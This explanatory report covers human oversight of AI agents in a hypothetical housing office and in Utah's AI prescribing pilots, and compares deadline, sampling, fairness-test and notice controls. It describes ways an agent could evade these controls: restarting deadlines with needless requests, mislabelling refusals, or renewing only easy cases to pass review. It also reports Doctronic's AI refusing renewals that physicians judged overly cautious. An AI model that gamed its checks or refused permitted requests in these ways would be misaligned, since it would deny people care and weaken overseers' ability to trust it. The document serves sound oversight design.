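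An office that isn't sure whether its ranking counts as an automated decision may ask a caseworker to glance at the list and sign it, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The signature would add little protection if the caseworker couldn't realistically compare 1,000 files. A cautious office might instead send all 800 unsuccessful applications for review, which would soon tire its caseworkers. The people affected may also have to go to court to find out whether they had a right to review. In the SCHUFA case, the court ruled more than three years after a regulator refused to act.

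A narrow trigger also leaves some cases unclear. Under WISeR, a refusal requires a clinician's review of medical need but a dismissal doesn't, so the label the company chooses determines whether that review is required. CMS limits dismissals to certain faults in a request, but a company might apply those limits loosely. In a June letter, the Office of Representative Suzan DelBene (2026) asked CMS how many requests each state's company had dismissed and what the five most common reasons were. Those figures would help show whether companies are dismissing requests that a clinician should have reviewed.

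## Controls that catch omissions

Most existing rules require human review only once there is a decision to review. An office that wants to catch stalling, failures to make contact and unfair rankings needs reviews that start even when its agent proposes nothing. A date, a gap between groups, a random draw or a request from an applicant could each trigger one.

### What happens when a deadline passes

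A deadline trigger uses a case's arrival date to check whether each required step is done on time, and responds if one is missing. This catches stalling, and also failure to contact someone if the required step is a message. It does little about unfairly low rankings, because an agent can rank someone unfairly and still answer on time.

The effect of a time limit depends on what happens when it expires. Software can escalate the case to a person, or a rule can treat the application as approved (deemed approval) or refused (deemed refusal). Planning authorities have long used both kinds of deemed decision, though for building projects rather than for people in need.

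The Planning Report (1991) described a California law that gave a city a year to decide on a project that needed an environmental impact report. If the city missed the deadline, the project was automatically approved, as long as the public had received notice, which the applicant could give if the city didn't. In England, some changes to a building's use need only a simplified check, and Bell Cornwell's *Prior Approval for Changes of Use* explains that a council's silence, typically for 56 days, can count as approval.

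Deemed approval discourages an authority from staying silent, but it also gives the authority a reason to refuse quickly. K&L Gates' *Prior Approval* discusses a case in which the High Court threw out a refusal that a council had issued after the 56-day limit. The law firm warned that the ruling might lead to more refusals just inside the limit, for example because an applicant had supplied too little information. The firm gave no count of such refusals.

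The housing office can't use deemed approval for appointments, because 800 automatic approvals would not create 800 appointments. It could use deemed approval for smaller steps that require little from the office, such as accepting a document as sufficient if nobody objects within a week.

If a council in New South Wales doesn't decide an application in time, the applicant can treat the delay as a refusal and appeal to a court on the merits of the project, as Min explains in *Deemed refusal after 40 business days*. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Stopping and resetting the DA assessment period clock*, 60% of the appeals under the relevant section in 2015 concerned such late decisions. But the figure doesn't show how many people with late applications never appealed, and someone with a building project is more likely to have a lawyer than someone who is about to lose their home.

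Deemed refusal would also undermine the housing office's gate. If an application counted as refused after 30 days without a decision, the agent could refuse anyone by not processing their file, and no caseworker would have to sign the refusal.

Escalation avoids this because a person has to look at the file. The work it creates depends on how many cases reach the deadline. If all 800 unsuccessful applicants were still waiting on day 30, a caseworker would receive 800 files at once. The office can prevent this by requiring the agent to send everyone a truthful answer by day 30, so that only the cases it misses go to a caseworker. The office also needs to control exemptions. Joshi and colleagues explain that AgenticRei, the system that tracks agents' obligations, lets a policy waive an obligation in specified circumstances. Such waivers are useful, but anyone who can grant them freely can also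 clear a backlog from the records without resolving the cases.

An agent can easily evade a deadline that it can restart. If the housing office's 30-day limit restarts whenever the agent asks for a document, requests on days 29, 58 and 87 can leave the case undecided until day 117 without a missed deadline. California's planning deadlines ran only once an application was complete, but the law also allowed an application to be "deemed complete", which limited how long a city could keep asking for more information.

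An information request can lead to a refusal. Under environmental rules quoted in a judgment published by Judiciary NI, a planning application in Northern Ireland counted as refused if the applicant didn't answer such a request within three months or an agreed extension. If the housing office had a similar rule, a needless request could end the case of someone who never saw the message.

It is unclear how often deadlines cause needless requests. The US tax agency asked unnecessary questions after long delays, not because a deadline was about to expire. A sensible precaution is to count the total time since a case arrived, allow one short pause for documents and have a caseworker approve any further request.

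### Priority that rises with waiting time

Ageing is a rule that raises a case's priority as it waits. A simple version is:

priority = urgency score + b × months waited

A higher b gives more weight to waiting. The software needs only the score and the arrival date, and nobody has to review anything. In an office that can keep up with its work, ageing stops newer cases from overtaking an old one forever. A related rule for overdue scans helped in the simulated Hamburg X-ray queue.

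The housing office can't keep up, so ageing would have the serious side effect of delaying even applicants with the highest score. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, that b is 1, and that applicants stay in the queue until they get an appointment. A woman with a score of 10 applies a year after the office opens. Someone who applied m months before her is ahead if their score is above 10 − m. All 2,000 applicants from the first two months are therefore ahead of her, along with half of the 10,000 from the next ten. At 200 appointments a month, the office takes 35 months from its opening to see these 7,000 people, so she waits 23 months.

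Without ageing, she would have had an appointment almost at once, but people with middling scores would never have had one. No value of b removes the shortage, so an office in this position may do better to promptly tell the people it can't help, and to use ageing only among applicants with similar needs.

Ageing catches part of the harm from deprioritising and stalling, but it doesn't help people who never entered the queue. An office can defeat it by closing an old case and opening a new one with today's date, and applicants can exploit it by applying before they need help.

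### Approving the ranking policy

A person can approve the criteria that produce the lists, and any later change to those criteria, instead of approving each list. For the housing office, the criteria would include the factors in the score, their weights, the instructions to the agent and the model it runs on. Replacing the model can reorder the applicants even if every written criterion stays the same.

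Soteria, the system that checks an agent's plans in advance, already relies on approval of this kind. An AI model turns a written policy into formal rules, and people then go through the policy clause by clause to check that the rules leave nothing out. According to He and colleagues, this check covers the enforceable rules about changes such as writing to a database. A housing office would have to extend it to required messages, because failing to send one doesn't change any record.

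A reviewer can't judge a change in weights from the numbers alone. The office could rerun last month's applications under the old and new criteria and show the reviewer who crosses the cutoff. If the change brings 20 people into the top 200 and pushes 20 out, the reviewer has 40 files to read instead of 1,000. These files are also the most informative, because they belong to the people the change would help or harm.

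This control catches unfair criteria, including those for deciding whom to contact and when. It misses errors in applying the criteria, such as misreading an eviction notice. A reviewer may also approve a bad rule, such as the hospital software's use of predicted cost as a measure of need.

The simplest way to evade policy approval is to write a vague policy. If the approved criterion is "prioritise by need", the agent decides what need means. An office can also evade approval by making a large change in several small steps. Joshi and colleagues describe something similar in financial services, where firms gradually relaxed an agent's confirmation requirements until a system with high-risk powers still had the oversight set up for a cautious pilot project. The reviewer should therefore compare each proposal with the last version that someone examined in full. AgenticRei records which version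 of the rules applied to each decision, which helps with later audits.

### Comparing groups

The four-fifths test divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and flags any ratio below 80%. It needs each applicant's outcome and group, so the office has to collect sensitive data such as ethnicity or disability. Most offices would count appointments, but the same test works for the share of applicants who received a message or who had an answer by day 30. It can therefore reveal whether some groups are contacted less often or kept waiting longer, as well as whether they are ranked lower.

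The test is unreliable for small groups. Suppose the office treats everyone fairly and 20 of the 1,000 applicants belong to one group. On average, four of the 20 get appointments. If only three do, their rate is 15%, about 75% of everyone else's, and the test raises a false alarm. Three or fewer would get appointments in about 41% of months by chance. Combining a year's results, with 240 applicants from the group, cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 6%, but a real problem could then continue for months before anyone noticed.

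With large groups, the test can pass a ranking that does real harm. If two equally needy groups of 500 get 111 and 89 appointments a month, the ratio is just over 80%, so the ranking passes. But it has moved 11 appointments a month from one group to the other, and an office that aimed only to pass the test could leave it that way indefinitely.

A fair ranking can also fail if the groups' needs differ. Suppose 150 people in the first group and 100 in the second are about to lose their homes, and the office divides its 200 appointments among them, giving each person the same chance. The first group gets about 120 and the second about 80, a ratio of 67%. Only an independent measure of need, such as caseworker interviews, can distinguish this case from a biased ranking.

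Selection rates can also hide a difference in attention. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, treat attention as something that a ranking distributes. Using e(k) for the chance that a reader examines rank k, the average exposure of a group G is:

Exposure(G) = (1/|G|) Σᵢ e(kᵢ)

The sum covers the group's members, and kᵢ is each member's rank. Suppose a caseworker always reads the first file in a list of ten, and the chance of reading each later file is ten percentage points lower than for the one before it. If five people from one group fill the top half and five from another fill the bottom half, the groups have average exposures of 80% and 30%. The list would still pass a four-fifths test based on the number of places each group gets, because each has five.

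Singh and Joachims' method can find the ranking most useful to the reader that also meets a chosen fairness rule, such as equal exposure or exposure in proportion to merit. The housing office uses a strict cutoff, so exposure there is the same as the selection rate and the extra calculation adds nothing.

Exposure is also hard to estimate. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites research showing that an unusual-looking item can attract more attention than its position suggests. It also discusses work on rankings where merit is uncertain, as need is here. An office could game any of these measures by changing who counts as an applicant. If it marks some of a group's files "incomplete" and leaves them out, the group's selection rate rises even though no more people have received help.

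### Random review of people passed over

Group rates can't show whether an agent passed over someone for an unusual reason. For that, a caseworker can read a random sample of files on which the agent took no helpful action. Suppose a share p of those people were wrongly passed over. The chance that one random file does not belong to such a person is 1 − p, so the chance that none of n files does is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, this must be no more than 5%:

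(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.02, the result is 148.3, so the caseworker needs 149 files.

| Share wrongly passed over | Files needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula assumes that the pool is very large and that the caseworker recognises every mistake. In a pool of only 550 people, about 130 files would be enough for the 2% case. If the caseworker spots only half of the mistakes, a 2% mistake rate is as hard to detect as a 1% rate, and the office needs 299 files.

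If a careful reading of 149 files turns up no mistakes, the office can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of all the files contain one, though not that none do. Checking a sample also lets the office correct few individual cases. If 16 of the 800 people without appointments were wrongly passed over, 149 files would include only about three of them. The main benefit comes from what the office does next, such as finding out why the agent missed those three and searching for others like them.

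Random review can cover harm by omission, ranking and delay if the office samples from its record of arrivals, because a sample of the agent's completed cases would leave out the stalled ones. The office should also choose the files after the agent has finished with them, so that neither the agent nor its managers can give those cases special treatment. Reviewers will still miss some mistakes, because a file may not mention that the applicant is in danger.

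### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a gradual move from approval gates to sampling. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

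As ASCO AI in Oncology describes it, the physicians' weekly sample doesn't include patients who got no prescription. It therefore misses anyone the system wrongly turns away. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla checks on patients every week and refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. This protects people who have started treatment. The harm from untreated acne is usually modest, but the company hopes to expand the program, and the same sampling rule would matter more for serious conditions.

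Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, monitors refusals more closely. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review every renewal decision before it takes effect for the first 250 patients and after it takes effect for the next 1,000. They then review 5–10% of processed renewals each month and analyse escalated cases every quarter. Doctronic must also report how many denied requests a physician reviewed and how often the physician agreed.

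These reports provide a rare measurement of how often an AI wrongly declines to act. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months, when the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and refused it in 28%. Physicians called 31% of the refusals "overly cautious". If that rate applies to all refusals, the AI was too cautious in about 9% of requests.

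When the recommendation was to renew, the first physician asked for more information 9% of the time, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so renewals that neither supported made up about 2% of all requests. Unnecessary caution was about four times as common. This comparison is slightly unfair because the renewals got a second opinion. Judged by the first physician alone, about 9% of all requests involved unnecessary caution and about 6% involved unsupported renewals.

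The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it, so the exact rates are uncertain. An unsafe renewal may also do more harm than a delay, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that people the system won't help can get a free video consultation. Still, reviewing only approved renewals would have missed the more common kind of disagreement.

Even Doctronic's reports may leave some patients out of the count of denials. If the software can't confirm a patient's identity or read the prescription label, it gives the patient a technical support address instead of passing the request to a physician.

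Legion Health is piloting an AI that renews psychiatric prescriptions in Utah. The pilot can move to lighter oversight only after physicians agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. A system could meet this standard by renewing only the easiest cases. A limit on mistaken refusals would prevent this.

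According to the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early status update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and there was not yet robust evidence on benefits. Incident reports are a weak test for omissions because a patient who goes without medicine may not connect the result with the software.

### Telling people where they stand

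A notice lets affected people review their own cases. It should give the person's status, the main reason for it and a way to reach a human. The housing agent could write, "We can't offer you an appointment this month. Your file has no eviction date. If you have one, reply here or ask for a caseworker." An applicant facing eviction could then supply the missing date, which no caseworker would have found in the file.

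Doctronic's contract lets patients ask for a physician at any point and requires the company to present that option clearly throughout the process. Utah also expects companies in these pilots to publish quarterly updates that disclose the current phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Patients can tell from the phase whether a physician is still checking every prescription.

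Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to tell anyone they interview for a publicly advertised job whether they have made a hiring decision, within 45 days of that person's last interview. The advertisement must also disclose any use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. But the duty to report the outcome covers only people who were interviewed, so an applicant whom the software ranked too low for an interview has no right to hear back under this rule.

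Notices are cheap to send, and the main cost is answering the replies. They directly remedy non-contact and make stalling easier to challenge, but the office can't send them to people it doesn't know about. Many people also don't request a review they are entitled to, as with denials in private Medicare plans. Those who ask for a caseworker may be more confident than those who stay silent, so their requests can't replace a random sample.

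An office can appear to comply while sending vague reasons or providing a "speak to a person" button that leads back to the agent. The office can check for this by having staff write in as applicants and timing how long they take to reach a caseworker.

### A month of reviews in the housing office

The housing office could combine these controls. The agent would have 30 days to offer each applicant an appointment or send an honest notice that none is available. The table shows the estimated number of files caseworkers would read in a month with 1,000 applications, assuming each unsuccessful application closed when the notice was sent and the applicant could reapply.

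| Control | Files to read | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Approving one change to the ranking criteria | 40 | Assumes that 20 people move into the top 200 and 20 move out |
| Escalating missed deadlines | 30 | Assumes that the agent misses 3% of them |
| Random review | 149 | Calculated from the formula, for a 2% error share |
| Requests for a caseworker | 40 | Assumes that 5% of 800 people ask |
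| **Total** | **259** | |

Someone would also have to read a monthly report on group rates and open more files if a gap persisted. At ten minutes each, 259 files take about 43 hours. A gate on every ranking would require 1,000 reviews, or about 167 hours, which is more than one full-time job. If the agent missed 20% of its deadlines and 30% of unsuccessful applicants asked for a caseworker, the total would rise from 259 files to 629. The saving therefore depends heavily on how well the agent performs and how many applicants ask for a caseworker.

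A gate on every ranking would find more individual mistakes if reviewers stayed attentive. Suppose 16 applicants were wrongly passed over and a caseworker recognises half of the mistakes they read. A caseworker who read every file would find eight mistakes, while one who read only the random sample would find one or two. They would read a similar number of files per mistake found, 125 with the gate and about 100 with the sample. The combination relies on deadlines, notices and better criteria to help the people the sample misses, and nobody has measured how many it would help.

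The existing gate on denials needs adjusting, because a caseworker will have to sign 800 notices if the office treats each one as a denial. The office could let the agent send notices that result only from the shortage, under criteria that a person has approved, and require a signature only for findings that someone is ineligible. The agent might then avoid the signature by citing the shortage when it has found someone ineligible, so the random review should also check that the reason in each notice matches the file.
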